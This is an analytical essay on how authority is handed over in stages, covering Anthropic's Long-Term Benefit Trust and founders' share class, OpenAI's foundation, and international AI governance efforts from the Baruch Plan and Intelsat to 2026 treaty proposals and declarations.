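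Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, and the heads of the Clinton Health Access Initiative and the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. The company therefore picked the first people who would constrain it, which was hard to avoid because no other body existed to choose them. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so on this account the company has no say in later elections. However, a self-electing group can drift from its purpose without anyone outside being able to correct it.

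### The milestones in the charter

The Trust was to elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, then three. Anthropic said a gradual transfer would let it correct the experimental structure before the Trust held full power. It also said that a young company may work best with simple governance, while a mature one affects more people and needs more checks. The Trust was due to gain the right to elect its first director in 2023, and Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority within four years.

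The charter set the final step of the transfer for 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Slow fundraising therefore could not delay the transfer beyond May 2027. The eight months gave the trustees time to find a director.

The weak point is the word "determined", because the clock started when the board found that the company had raised the money, not when the money arrived. This left the decision to a board on which the Trust did not yet have a majority. The directors had little room to dispute the answer, since an accountant can count funds raised, unlike progress towards AGI. They could have delayed the finding, but only until the long-stop date.

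By November 2024 Anthropic had raised about $13.7 billion. If the board had made its determination by then, the right to a third director arose no later than July 2025, nearly two years before the long-stop date.

The trustees used their rights more slowly than they received them. The Trust appointed Jay Kreps, a software executive, to the board in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in May 2025. Jason Matheny of RAND left the Trust in December 2023, and Christiano, probably the trustee who knew most about technical AI safety, left in April 2024. The remaining trustees replaced neither of them for some time, so the Trust was approaching a board majority with two of its five places empty, and none of the milestones in the charter depended on whether those places were filled.

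The old balance of power can also persist if the Trust doesn't use its right to elect directors. If it may elect three of five directors but has filled only one seat, its director is outnumbered by the other two. The charter fixed when each right arose, but a drafter should also set a deadline for using it, such as 120 days, and name someone to fill the seat if the trustees don't.

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). By then, the Trust elected four of the board's seven directors through its single share, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Formally, the transfer was complete six months before the long-stop date. However, Zvi, who read the full prospectus, calls one of the Trust's seats "trickier"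 than the others. If the trustees do not have a free choice for that seat, they freely choose only three of the seven directors, less than a majority.

### The stockholders' failsafe

Most changes to the Trust need the trustees' agreement. As a failsafe, Anthropic also allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required share rises as the Trust gains power, because Anthropic expected to need fewer corrections as it gained experience and expected the stakes to grow.

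As Anthropic describes the failsafe, stockholders with enough votes can cancel the arrangement without showing that the Trust has failed at anything. The rising threshold also has the drawback that cancelling is easiest at the start, when the Trust elects one director and has given almost no evidence of how it would use a majority, and harder once that evidence exists. That order is still better if the main fear is that investors will end the Trust the first time it costs them money.

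The 2024 essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that this fear might be justified. Stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the Trust, and Anthropic had not published the details or shown publicly that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The essay was partly about honesty, because Anthropic usually cited the Trust as a reason to believe that the company would put safety ahead of profit.

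Some of this is in the charter, which anyone can obtain from the state of Delaware. In the version that critics examined in 2024, changing the provisions on the Trust required a special threshold of stockholders' votes and the approval of at least 75 percent of the board, which means four directors on a board of five. Once the Trust had elected three of the five, the other two would need the support of two Trust directors. The Trust can also remove directors it has elected, so investors would have trouble weakening it by amending the charter without its consent.

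Some of the rules are outside the charter, in a separate Trust Agreement that governs the trustees and was not public in 2024. Outsiders could not tell how large a majority was needed to amend it, which shares counted towards that majority, or who held those shares. The agreement also allows the company, and groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough, to enforce the Trust's terms. This may be an ordinary provision that applies only when trustees break the rules, but its effect depends on the wording.

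"Powerless" was therefore too strong a word for the Trust, which could elect directors and was well protected against changes to the charter. But the essay was right that outsiders could not measure the Trust's power. A paper by Fried and Reiter, described in Fortune (2026), also finds that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors can terminate the Trust.

### The founders' share

Anthropic's first confidential draft of its prospectus had no special share for founders, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a lawyer's comparison of seven drafts. A later draft added one. The version Anthropic made public on 26 October divides its common stock into five classes, only one of which is for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) sets out what each class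 can do.

| Class | Who holds it | General votes | Other rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% | A share in the company's value |
| F | Founder LLC, a company that belongs to the seven co-founders | 50.1%, however many Class A shares exist | None |
| T | The Trust | None | Elects and removes most of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Votes on certain limited matters |
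| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires them | A share in the company's value; usually becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |

Founder LLC decides by majority, so any four of the seven founders can direct its 50.1 percent of the vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If they can't agree, its votes are cast in proportion to everyone else's, which leaves the decision to the other stockholders. Each founder also owns ordinary shares that carry about 1.6 percent of the total vote after the listing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Those shares add about 11 percent, so the seven founders control about 61 percent if they vote together.

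The Class F share carries no vote on the Trust's directors, but it determines who fills the other three seats. Public stockholders therefore cannot elect any directors if the founders are united. Amazon and Google each own a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offering price, but Zvi reports that they received Class N shares, which carry no general voting rights.

One safety argument for this is that, without the founders' share, a buyer with a large enough block of stock could take the non-Trust seats and press for higher returns even if that meant less caution. The filing describes the seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They have also pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. That should weaken their financial motives, although a founder can want the company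 to win for reasons other than money.

The argument against it is that the founders run the company the board is supposed to supervise. Dario Amodei is the chief executive, and his sister Daniela is president and chairs the board. Anthropic is also a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from some requirements for independent directors. According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee for nominations and corporate governance. No founders sit on the safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, who heads the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

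Adding the founders' share did not reduce the number of directors the Trust elects. It did change who might be able to reduce it.

### Can founders and employees overrule the Trust?

Zvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If this means they can choose the Trust's directors against the trustees' wishes, the cover of the prospectus contradicts it, since the founders' 50.1 percent applies only to the other directors. If it means they can change or end the Trust's powers, the claim is plausible, because Class E stock lets employees vote on certain limited matters, and changes to the Trust would be an obvious candidate. Zvi adds that an employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares that employee has pledged to charity.

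The cover does not list those matters or state how large a majority a change to the Trust needs. It describes the Trust as "generally" having authority over its directors, which leaves room for exceptions. Settling the question requires knowing whether Class E stock votes on changes to the Trust, what majority a change requires, and whether the board must also approve it, as under the earlier charter. If the old 75 percent rule still applied to a board of seven, six directors would have to agree, including at least three of the Trust's four.

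If 75 percent of the general votes could end the Trust (a threshold invented for illustration) and Class F counted, the founders would start with 61.3 percent and need another 13.7 points, or about 35 percent of the votes that other stockholders hold. At a threshold of 85 percent, also invented, they would need about 61 percent of those votes. The other stockholders, with 38.7 percent between them, could not reach either threshold without the founders.

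On these assumptions, the founders' share protects the Trust from investors but exposes it to the founders. That tradeoff is good if the Trust is most likely to clash with outside investors over returns, but not if it is most likely to clash with the managers over a release, because a failsafe works best when held by someone who is not party to the dispute.

Requiring employees' consent would provide some protection, since the founders could not act alone. Employees know a great deal about the company's models, and some might refuse to weaken the Trust. But they work for the founders, and their shares would lose value if the Trust held back a profitable product.

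### What happens when the founders leave

The founders' share has no expiry date and ends only when enough founders have gone. According to press reports of the filing, once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the Class F and Class E stock end. These periods and the rules for counting days are worth checking in the charter itself before relying on them.

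In the timeline below, one of the last three founders leaves on day 0. The timeline assumes that the reported periods are right, that day 1 is the first full day with two founders, and that the founders' share keeps its votes throughout the transition.

| Day | Who directs the general votes | What the Trust controls | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The two remaining founders, with 50.1% if they agree | Its four seats | The 90-day count is about to start |
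| 89 | The same two founders | Its four seats | One more day to go; a third founder's return would stop the count |
| 90 | The same two founders | Its four seats | The 90 days are complete and the 450-day transition begins |
| 539 | The same two founders | Its four seats | The last full day before the change |
| 540 | Class A stockholders | Its four seats | Class F and Class E end; the staggered board begins |

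If the charter counted the day of departure as the first of the 90, each change would come a day earlier, and the founders would lose control on day 539. That day could decide a contested vote, so the clause should specify which day counts as the first and at what hour the change takes effect.

So two people could direct a majority of the general votes for nearly 18 months. If they disagreed, neither would have a majority of Founder LLC, and the share's votes would presumably follow those of the other stockholders. The long transition gives investors time to prepare and prevents a sudden change of control after an unexpected death or resignation. It would also let two founders keep the special share for another year and a half if the other five resigned over a dispute about safety.

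From day 540, the board would divide into three groups of similar size with staggered three-year terms, so about a third of the seats would come up for election each year. Companies once widely used this structure to slow hostile takeovers. If each group included one of the three seats that the Trust does not fill, a hostile buyer would need three annual elections to win all three and would still hold a minority of the board.

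Zvi expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but that depends on the failsafe. The founders' votes on general matters would pass to ordinary stockholders, not to the Trust, and the employees' special votes would disappear at the same time. If the failsafe counts general votes, investors could then try to end the Trust without the founders' consent for the first time since the listing. If the seven founders had kept all their shares, they would still have about 22 percent of the general votes even after leaving the company, enough to block a change needing 85 percent but not one needing 75 percent. The filing also provides for the end of the Class T stock itself. KSL reports that directors would remain subject to provisions on the public benefit purpose even if the holder of that stock were not bound by Anthropic's mission.

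This second transfer may be a long way off. If each of the seven founders independently has a 5 percent chance of leaving in any year, the chance that a given founder leaves within ten years is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. At least five must leave to start the process, and the chance of that within ten years is only about 10 percent. If the yearly chance of leaving were 10 percent, the chance of at least five leaving would be about 54 percent. The assumption of independence is doubtful because the founders left OpenAI together and might also leave Anthropic together, which would make an early transfer more likely than the first estimate of 10 percent suggests.

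The trigger is at least easy to verify if the charter specifies who counts as a founder. Anthropic names the seven founders. It acknowledges that people often call Benjamin Mann, who has worked there since January 2021, a co-founder too, but he is not a member of Founder LLC. Without a list of names, his arrival or departure might have led to a lawsuit over whether the countdown was running.

### OpenAI's foundation

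OpenAI also placed a body with a public mission above a commercial company, but it did not transfer control in stages or tie it to milestones. Its non-profit parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation, already controlled the business before the October 2025 restructuring and kept the right to appoint and remove the directors of the new public benefit corporation. Investors did not gain the right to elect directors.

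The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, let the restructuring go ahead on conditions. In safety and security decisions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' returns. The foundation's safety committee can require safeguards and halt a model's release. The company must also give state officials advance notice of major governance changes.

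These powers are stronger in some respects than those of Anthropic's trustees, who can change the directors but cannot themselves stop a release. The main criticism is that the foundation's board overlaps with the company's. When the restructuring took effect, seven of the foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. Directors who have just approved a risky release for the company are unlikely to use the foundation's powers to remove themselves for it. Delaware's conditions gave the foundation a year to have at least two directors, including the safety committee's chair, who did not serve on the company's board. Two directors can put an objection on the record, but they can't outvote the rest.

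Shared directors have the advantage of knowing what the company is doing, whereas trustees who meet occasionally may depend on managers to tell them. A foundation with an entirely separate board could therefore have full formal authority but very little control in practice. To keep a separate board informed, a drafter could give it its own staff and a right to the company's internal risk reports.

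According to the paper that Fortune describes, Anthropic is the better model of the two, although it has not resolved the tension between mission and profit. Its investors can end the Trust, which a reader concerned mainly with safety might count against the company. OpenAI's investors have no equivalent power over the foundation, and investors with no lawful way out may press for a change by other means. If OpenAI's structure makes it hard to list at a reasonable valuation, a critic quoted in Fortune would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify their agreement.

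If so, the attorneys general hold something close to a failsafe at OpenAI. They are more suitable than stockholders because they don't profit from a higher share price. But they face elections and political pressure, and may know little about AI. They might also act only when a company proposes a change, instead of checking regularly whether the arrangement works.

### What these triggers measure

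The fact that four years have passed is no evidence of whether a trustee can recognise a dangerous plan. Money raised is a little more informative, because a company with more of it can buy more computing power, train more capable models and affect more people. But a fixed dollar threshold goes out of date. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by 30 June 2026, according to Zvi, so the $6 billion milestone was about 4 percent of that sum. The milestone marked when Anthropic became a large company by 2023 standards rather than when its models became dangerous.

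The departure of founders is a different kind of signal. It shows that people whom investors and employees trusted are gone, and the rule treats this as a reason to end the founders' special power. It doesn't measure whether the remaining founders still deserve trust, or whether the stockholders who gain the votes will use them well. The countdown would be the same whether founders left because AI had become safe and dull or because they thought the company had become reckless.

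There are still good reasons to use such triggers. A court can verify whether they have been met, while there is no accepted test of a trustee's judgement. Triggers also let investors know the terms before buying. Investors who paid $81.3 billion for shares in November 2026 could read in the prospectus that they would not control the board. The investors of 2023 accepted a later loss of control when the company was worth a small fraction of its present value. They might have refused once a board majority was valuable enough to contest.

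A readiness test could also have done harm. Stockholders would have kept control if the Trust failed it, which would have given them a reason to withhold information from the trustees or dispute the result. The long-stop date removed that reason. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in the same year, which shows how easily a company can revise a promise that no outsider can enforce.

The arrangement lacks a set of duties for the Trust that would run alongside the milestones without delaying them. The charter could require the trustees to fill any vacancy among themselves within 90 days, to include at least two people with technical knowledge of AI, and to receive the company's internal risk assessments. Zvi thinks the Trust still looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety, and requiring technical knowledge would address that directly. If the trustees failed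 to fill a place, a Delaware court could appoint someone from a list they had published in advance. Some of those appointees would be poor choices, and court proceedings take time. But in 2024 the 90-day limit would have required action on each of the two vacancies while the transfer of board seats continued on schedule.

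## Passing authority from states to an international body

Anthropic's investors could accept a later loss of control partly because a Delaware court can hold both sides to the charter. No court has comparable power over governments that give an international body powers over AI. If one government keeps its promise and another breaks its own, the first may already have given up something it cannot recover. The order and size of the steps therefore matter even more between states than inside a company.

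### The commitment problem

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when a settlement would spare both of them the losses of war. One of his answers is that a state may be unable to commit to honouring the settlement if circumstances later change in its favour.

Suppose states A and B disagree over something worth 100. A has a 70 percent chance of winning a conflict, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. A can expect 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 from a conflict, so it will reject any settlement that gives it less. Now suppose the settlement requires A to give up a technology, which lowers its chance of winning to 40 percent. A could then expect only 30 from a conflict. B can promise A 60, but once A has given up the technology, B can cut the offer to 30 and A will have to accept. A foresees this and keeps the technology, although a settlement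 that B could not break would have spared the two states a combined loss of 20.

Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traces several apparently different causes of war to this mechanism. The danger is greatest when a rapid shift in power is large relative to what both sides save by not fighting. In the example, B could probably compensate A before the transfer for a loss of 5, but compensating A for a loss of 30 would be much harder.

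Advanced AI fits this account well. A government that halts its companies' largest training runs, or shares their model weights with a common laboratory, gives up military and economic strength. If a rival continues in secret, it may be ahead before anyone finds out. Weights and research methods are also easy to copy and impossible to take back. Handing them to an international body instead of directly to the rival reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the rival will probably have votes and staff there.

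### Why small steps can help, and when they fail

Joel Watson's *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (1999) models two partners who don't know whether the other wants to cooperate or is waiting for a chance to cheat. If they start with low stakes and raise them over time, a cheat has to either take a small gain now or behave well for a while in the hope of a larger one. Each completed step is therefore some evidence of good faith, but only weak evidence if a patient cheat would have completed it too. This is a reason not to leave the most valuable item until the end.

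*Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 2002) models cooperation that can't be undone. For example, a state that has already published its research can't take it back, so it can punish cheating only by refusing to cooperate further. This threat weakens as less remains to be done. In the model, cooperation has to grow gradually, and in some versions it never reaches the level best for both sides.

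A simple calculation shows how many steps a transfer might need. Suppose several states each transfer authority worth 100 in n equal steps. At any step, a state can cheat by keeping its own share while the others hand over theirs, which gains it the value of one step, 100/n. The others then end the arrangement, and the cheat loses a continuing benefit worth 10, such as access to shared models or foreign markets. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

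100/n ≤ 10, which means n ≥ 10.

With four steps, each is worth 25, and a state that cheats at the first comes out 15 ahead. With ten steps, a state that cheats only breaks even, so a careful drafter would use more than ten.

The benefit of complying also has to continue after the last step. If it consists only of the steps still to come, a state has nothing to lose by cheating at the last step, and will cheat. The other states expect this and refuse to take that step, so a state has nothing to lose by cheating at the step before it either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step, back to the first.

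| Change to the invented example | What cheating gains and costs | Smallest number of equal steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gains one step, costs 10 | 10 |
| Inspectors discover cheating one step late | Gains two steps, costs 10 | 20 |
| Inspectors discover only half of all cheating | Gains one step, costs 5 on average | 20 |
| Both of these | Gains two steps, costs 5 on average | 40 |
| One item is worth 30 and nobody can divide it | Gains 30 at that step, costs 10 | No number is enough |

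The example also assumes that authority keeps the same value during the transfer. Suppose that AI progress doubles the value of a state's remaining authority every year, while the continuing benefit stays at 10. With quarterly steps, the state hands over 10 and keeps 90, but three months later the 90 has grown to 107. The transfer never ends, because the remaining authority gains more value between steps than the state hands over at each one. With monthly steps, the transfer would finish at the fifteenth step. If the benefit also doubled every year, ten steps would again be enough. A benefit that improves with AI, such as access to a shared model, is therefore better than a fixed payment.

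### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, when no other country had the bomb, the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control in stages. The offer began with a report that March by a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and an advisory panel under David Lilienthal that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage uranium and thorium mines and run the plants that could make material for bombs. The panel thought that inspection alone would fail if countries kept such plants, because a legal plant could switch to making bombs. States could do less dangerous work under licence.

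President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan. In his speech to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946, Baruch added to it the requirements that punishment for violators be certain and that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to use its veto to escape punishment. He left the exact schedule to the treaty, but the order was roughly as follows.

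| Order | What the United States would give up | What the Soviet Union and others would give up |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough scientific information for the negotiations | The right to veto punishment for violations |
| Next | Control of its ores, and the knowledge that the authority needs to start work | Secrecy about their uranium and thorium, and control of their mines |
| Then | Its plants for making bomb material | The right to build such plants themselves |
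| Last, once the controls work | Bomb production, its existing bombs and its remaining know-how | Nothing further, but they stay under the controls |

The United States proposed its sequence of steps in response to the commitment problem. It could not take back knowledge once it had shared it, so it would share it only as the controls took effect. But the Soviet Union's early steps were irreversible too. A survey of Soviet territory would have shown foreigners where mines and factories were, and this information was valuable to the United States, the only country with atomic bombs.

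The United States could also keep making bombs during the early stages, with no date for stopping. The last stage would begin once an "adequate" system of control was working, but Baruch did not say who would decide this. Soviet leaders could reasonably expect the decision to fall to the United States and its friends, who had a majority in the UN.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months of the ban taking effect. A system of control would follow, and the veto would remain. The Soviet Union was building a bomb at the time, and the United States would have given up its whole advantage before anyone could check for such a program.

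On 30 December the commission endorsed the American approach by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. A system of control without the Soviet Union would have been of little use, and the talks went on for years without agreement. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

The argument over whether a better sequence could have saved the plan began before the talks failed. In July 1946 Henry Wallace, the Commerce Secretary, wrote to Truman that the lack of Soviet enthusiasm was no surprise. He argued that the plan asked other countries to disclose their resources and stop military research, while the United States would decide at its own discretion when to share what it knew. Wallace wanted to replace this discretion with a commitment to disclose information and destroy bombs at a specified time, or in return for specified actions by others. Baruch replied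 that Wallace had misunderstood the plan, and in September Truman dismissed Wallace for publicly criticising his policy towards the Soviet Union.

Historians have mostly doubted that a different timetable would have been enough. Barton Bernstein (1974), in *The Quest for Security*, concluded that neither government would take the risks the other required. Larry Gerber (1982), in *The Baruch Plan and the Origins of the Cold War*, put more weight on the assumption behind the American proposals that the United States would shape the postwar order. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) describes how Stalin made the bomb an urgent priority in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the American plan. On that account, Stalin was unlikely to give up the project for anything on offer.

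Later events support the doubters. In 1948 Soviet delegates proposed that the ban and the controls take effect at the same time, which met part of the American objection to Gromyko's order. But the two sides still disagreed about who would own the plants, what inspectors could see and whether the veto would apply, and the proposal failed. The American plan also offered the Soviet Union little continuing benefit. In 1946 Soviet scientists, with help from spies, were three years from a bomb, while the authority could offer only peaceful atomic energy, which was not yet producing electricity anywhere. Wallace's change was worth making because it would have removed the vaguest part of the American offer, but it would probably not have been enough.

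### Intelsat

The United States was also well ahead in satellite communications in the early 1960s, and in that field it did give up control in stages. Congress had created a private company, Comsat, to represent the country in a global satellite system. In August 1964 the United States and its first partners signed interim agreements that set up the organisation later known as Intelsat.

| Date | Comsat's position in Intelsat |
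|---|---|
| 1964 | Holds 61 percent of the investment and votes, with a guarantee that new members will not push it below 50.6 percent; manages the system |
| 1973 | Loses the guarantee under the permanent agreements; can cast at most 40 percent of the board's votes; goes on managing the system under a six-year contract |
| End of 1976 | Intelsat has its own director general as chief executive |
| 1979 | The contract ends, and Intelsat's own staff take over technical management |

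Even at the start, Comsat could not decide important matters alone. It needed the support of other members with at least 12.5 percentage points of the vote, although nobody could outvote it. Under the interim agreements, members were to receive a report on permanent arrangements by the start of 1969 and aimed to have them in force a year later. The negotiations took more than two years, and the permanent agreements entered into force in February 1973, three years behind schedule. The interim terms applied in the meantime, so the delay did not harm Comsat. It harmed the other members less than it might have, because the satellites were working and their use was growing.

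Under the permanent agreements, each member's share of the investment followed its share of the traffic. Comsat's share fell as other countries used the system more, and was roughly a quarter by the 1980s. This is a good design for a gradual transfer because anyone could check the traffic figures, the shares moved in small steps, and members didn't need Comsat's permission for each one.

In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that Intelsat is a closer comparison for an international project to build AGI than the usual ones, the Manhattan Project and the European physics laboratory CERN. Intelsat was a jointly owned commercial system, and they argue that AGI would be a general-purpose technology with mainly commercial uses. They see Intelsat as proof that a country with a large lead in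 an important technology can share it and do better than it would have alone, while its partners also gain.

Intelsat is a useful comparison for designing interim terms. A leading country may join a project more readily if it starts with a majority, and its partners may accept that majority if the agreement sets a date for renegotiating it. Drafters of an AGI agreement would want a stronger deadline than Intelsat's, since three more years of majority control could matter far more than it did for satellites.

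There are serious objections to extending the comparison. An international telephone call needs a ground station at each end, so the United States could not have run a global system without partners, whereas a country might build AGI alone. The continuing benefit that held Intelsat together might therefore be missing. Giving up votes in a telephone system also did little to change the military balance, but the majority holder in an AGI project might become so strong during the interim period that it no longer needed to honour the second stage. Intelsat also never included the main rival, as the Soviet Union stayed out during the Cold War and set up its own system, Intersputnik. An AGI project among allies could likewise leave out China, but this would leave the most dangerous race unchanged.

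### Stages and exit conditions in AI proposals

*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, has three phases. In the first phase, safety, governments prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, stability, states build a lasting system of international oversight. In the third, flourishing, people develop powerful AI under human control, drawing on a better scientific understanding of how such systems work. Apart from the 20-year period, the plan defines the phases by their aims, and it has no test that a certifier could use to decide when the international system is stable enough for the third phase.

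The draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would start with a coalition led by the United States and China. It sets precise limits on training runs but would lift them only when researchers have solved the main alignment problems, a condition about as hard to certify as those in the Statement on Superintelligence. It handles entry much better. States would register and monitor clusters with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and inspectors would check how owners use them.

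Chips suit a step-by-step transfer better than model weights or research do. Inspectors can count them, a state can move a tenth of them at a time into monitored data centres, and a state that catches another cheating can take its own chips back. But states can also hide chips. If inspectors find only half of the undeclared clusters, the earlier table suggests that the states need about twice as many steps.

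*Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (Christoph, 2024) describes a transfer in the most detail. IAIGO would be a treaty organisation under the UN that enforces a worldwide moratorium on unauthorised AGI development, coordinates research and shares the benefits. In the first phase, states would spend 18 to 24 months negotiating and ratifying the treaty. In the second, the organisation would spend 24 to 36 months hiring staff and running four pilot programmes. In the third, it would enforce the moratorium everywhere.

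The pilots would be a good basis for transition conditions. Cloud companies would help to track computing power in one region, three laboratories would work together on alignment, African countries would receive technology for healthcare, and officials would rehearse their response to a misuse of AGI. Outside auditors would compare the results with measures fixed beforehand, but most of these measures have no numbers. The tracking system has to keep false alarms "below a threshold", and the proposal leaves the emergency team's target response time blank. The clearest numerical target is at least three peer-reviewed papers from the laboratories, which would be little evidence of whether IAIGO could detect a secret training run.

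The pilots' results would guide decisions about expanding each programme, but Christoph starts the third phase on a schedule, whatever the results. The start date is year 4 in the summary, year 5 in the appendix, and in the main text three to four years after states adopt the treaty. IAIGO would begin enforcing the moratorium only in the third phase, so it is unclear when enforcement would start. A treaty would need one date and a rule for what happens if the pilots fail.

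The proposal does set numerical tests for AI systems, which must comply with safety protocols 99.99 percent of the time and obey every emergency order to halt before they go into use. It also sets targets for IAIGO in the third phase, including detection of all unauthorised AGI development and a false-alarm rate below 0.1 percent. Neither target would work well as a readiness criterion. Nobody can confirm that inspectors found every secret project, which is why the invented institute's criterion counts only staged ones. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent may be too high. If IAIGO screened a million training runs, ten of them illegal, it could catch all ten and still raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real.

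Christoph is more convincing on the commitment problem. Members would get preferential access to advanced research and computing power, a continuing benefit that discourages cheating. Major powers would also have weighted votes. This may be necessary to get them to join, but the states with the most to hide would then have the most influence over inspections.

| Proposal | What opens the next stage | Test, date or aim? |
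|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | 20 years without superintelligence, then a stable international system | A duration, then aims |
| Draft agreement by Scher and colleagues | A solution to the main alignment problems | An aim, although the limits during the halt are testable |
| IAIGO | Ratification, then the passing of years | An event, then dates; the pilots lack most of their pass marks |

All three would also have states accept the largest restriction in one step, when the ban or moratorium takes effect. That may be unavoidable if the danger is close, but it means that the stages do less to solve the commitment problem than they appear to, and that verification has to work from the first day.

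### The Finnish–Norwegian call

Governments are discussing a much smaller step. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published the appeal *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks companies for mandatory pre-release testing and independent evaluation, and asks governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. It also calls on UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

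Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries supported the call at its launch, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They include the leaders of Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, the foreign ministers of Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, and the president of the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, as the Hindustan Times noted. Russia did not sign either, so the call has no support from the five permanent members of the Security Council. Companies in the United States and China build most of the leading models.

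The power to convene states is weak, but it is a reasonable first step. A state gives up very little by agreeing to attend a meeting, so it has little to gain by cheating. However, the call has no legal force and doesn't name the capabilities, tests or certifier needed to make the trigger work. If only the company knows that its model has crossed a threshold, the institution may never learn that it should call a meeting. It is also unclear what would happen at the meeting. A treaty could require a national testing institute to report a crossing within 48 hours and the states to meet within a week. Further training would pause for 30 days unless the states voted against the pause. This would give states a reason to attend, but it would also make the United States and China less likely to join.

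AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, criticised the call for a different reason. Cash.ch reports that the group's head, Matthias Spielkamp, told the press that governments were losing control of the companies, not of the technology. He said a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, while the companies carried on. In his view, the EU and the US government could act now by enforcing existing European rules and laws against hacking, and by holding developers liable. He said the irresponsible behaviour would soon end if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

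Spielkamp is right about how long negotiations take, as the Baruch and Intelsat talks show. National enforcement would also produce evidence and trained inspectors that an international body could use later. But national enforcement does not solve the commitment problem. If Europe and the United States punished their own developers severely and China did not, each would worry about falling behind, which would discourage enforcement. Governments can enforce their own laws while negotiating an international body, provided they don't use the negotiations as an excuse not to.

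Two days after the call, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned there that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and describes China as taking the opposite position. Dario Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems that let states assess models and verify compliance (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). This resembles Watson's advice to start small. Most governments have already renounced biological weapons, so a ban on using AI to make them would require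 little further sacrifice, and compliance would reveal little about whether governments would keep a more demanding promise.

### The Paris declaration and the Bridgetown summit

On 9 November 2026, President Macron of France held a video meeting with about 50 leaders, researchers and company heads. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI safety and security, or Paris declaration. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists as signatories the leaders of nine countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI but not Google, Meta or xAI. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the meeting, but the participant list included no official EU representatives, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*.

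The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers commit to disclosing known risks and building mechanisms that can shut down their models, even during training and internal use. These commitments are useful, especially the last, because several of the 2026 incidents happened before release. But authority stays with the developers, who operate the shutdown mechanisms, and with national authorities, which set or recognise the safety standards. The text goes no further towards an international body than "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Britain and France, which had not signed the September call for a new institution, could sign this text without accepting that such an institution should exist.

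Two weeks later Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. In a video message, Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call, and argued that companies should have to accept its principles to gain access to markets (dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). If governments adopted this idea, it would create a continuing benefit that companies would lose by cheating, which most staged agreements lack. Its value would depend on who judged compliance, and the principles are too general for a customs officer or a court to apply.

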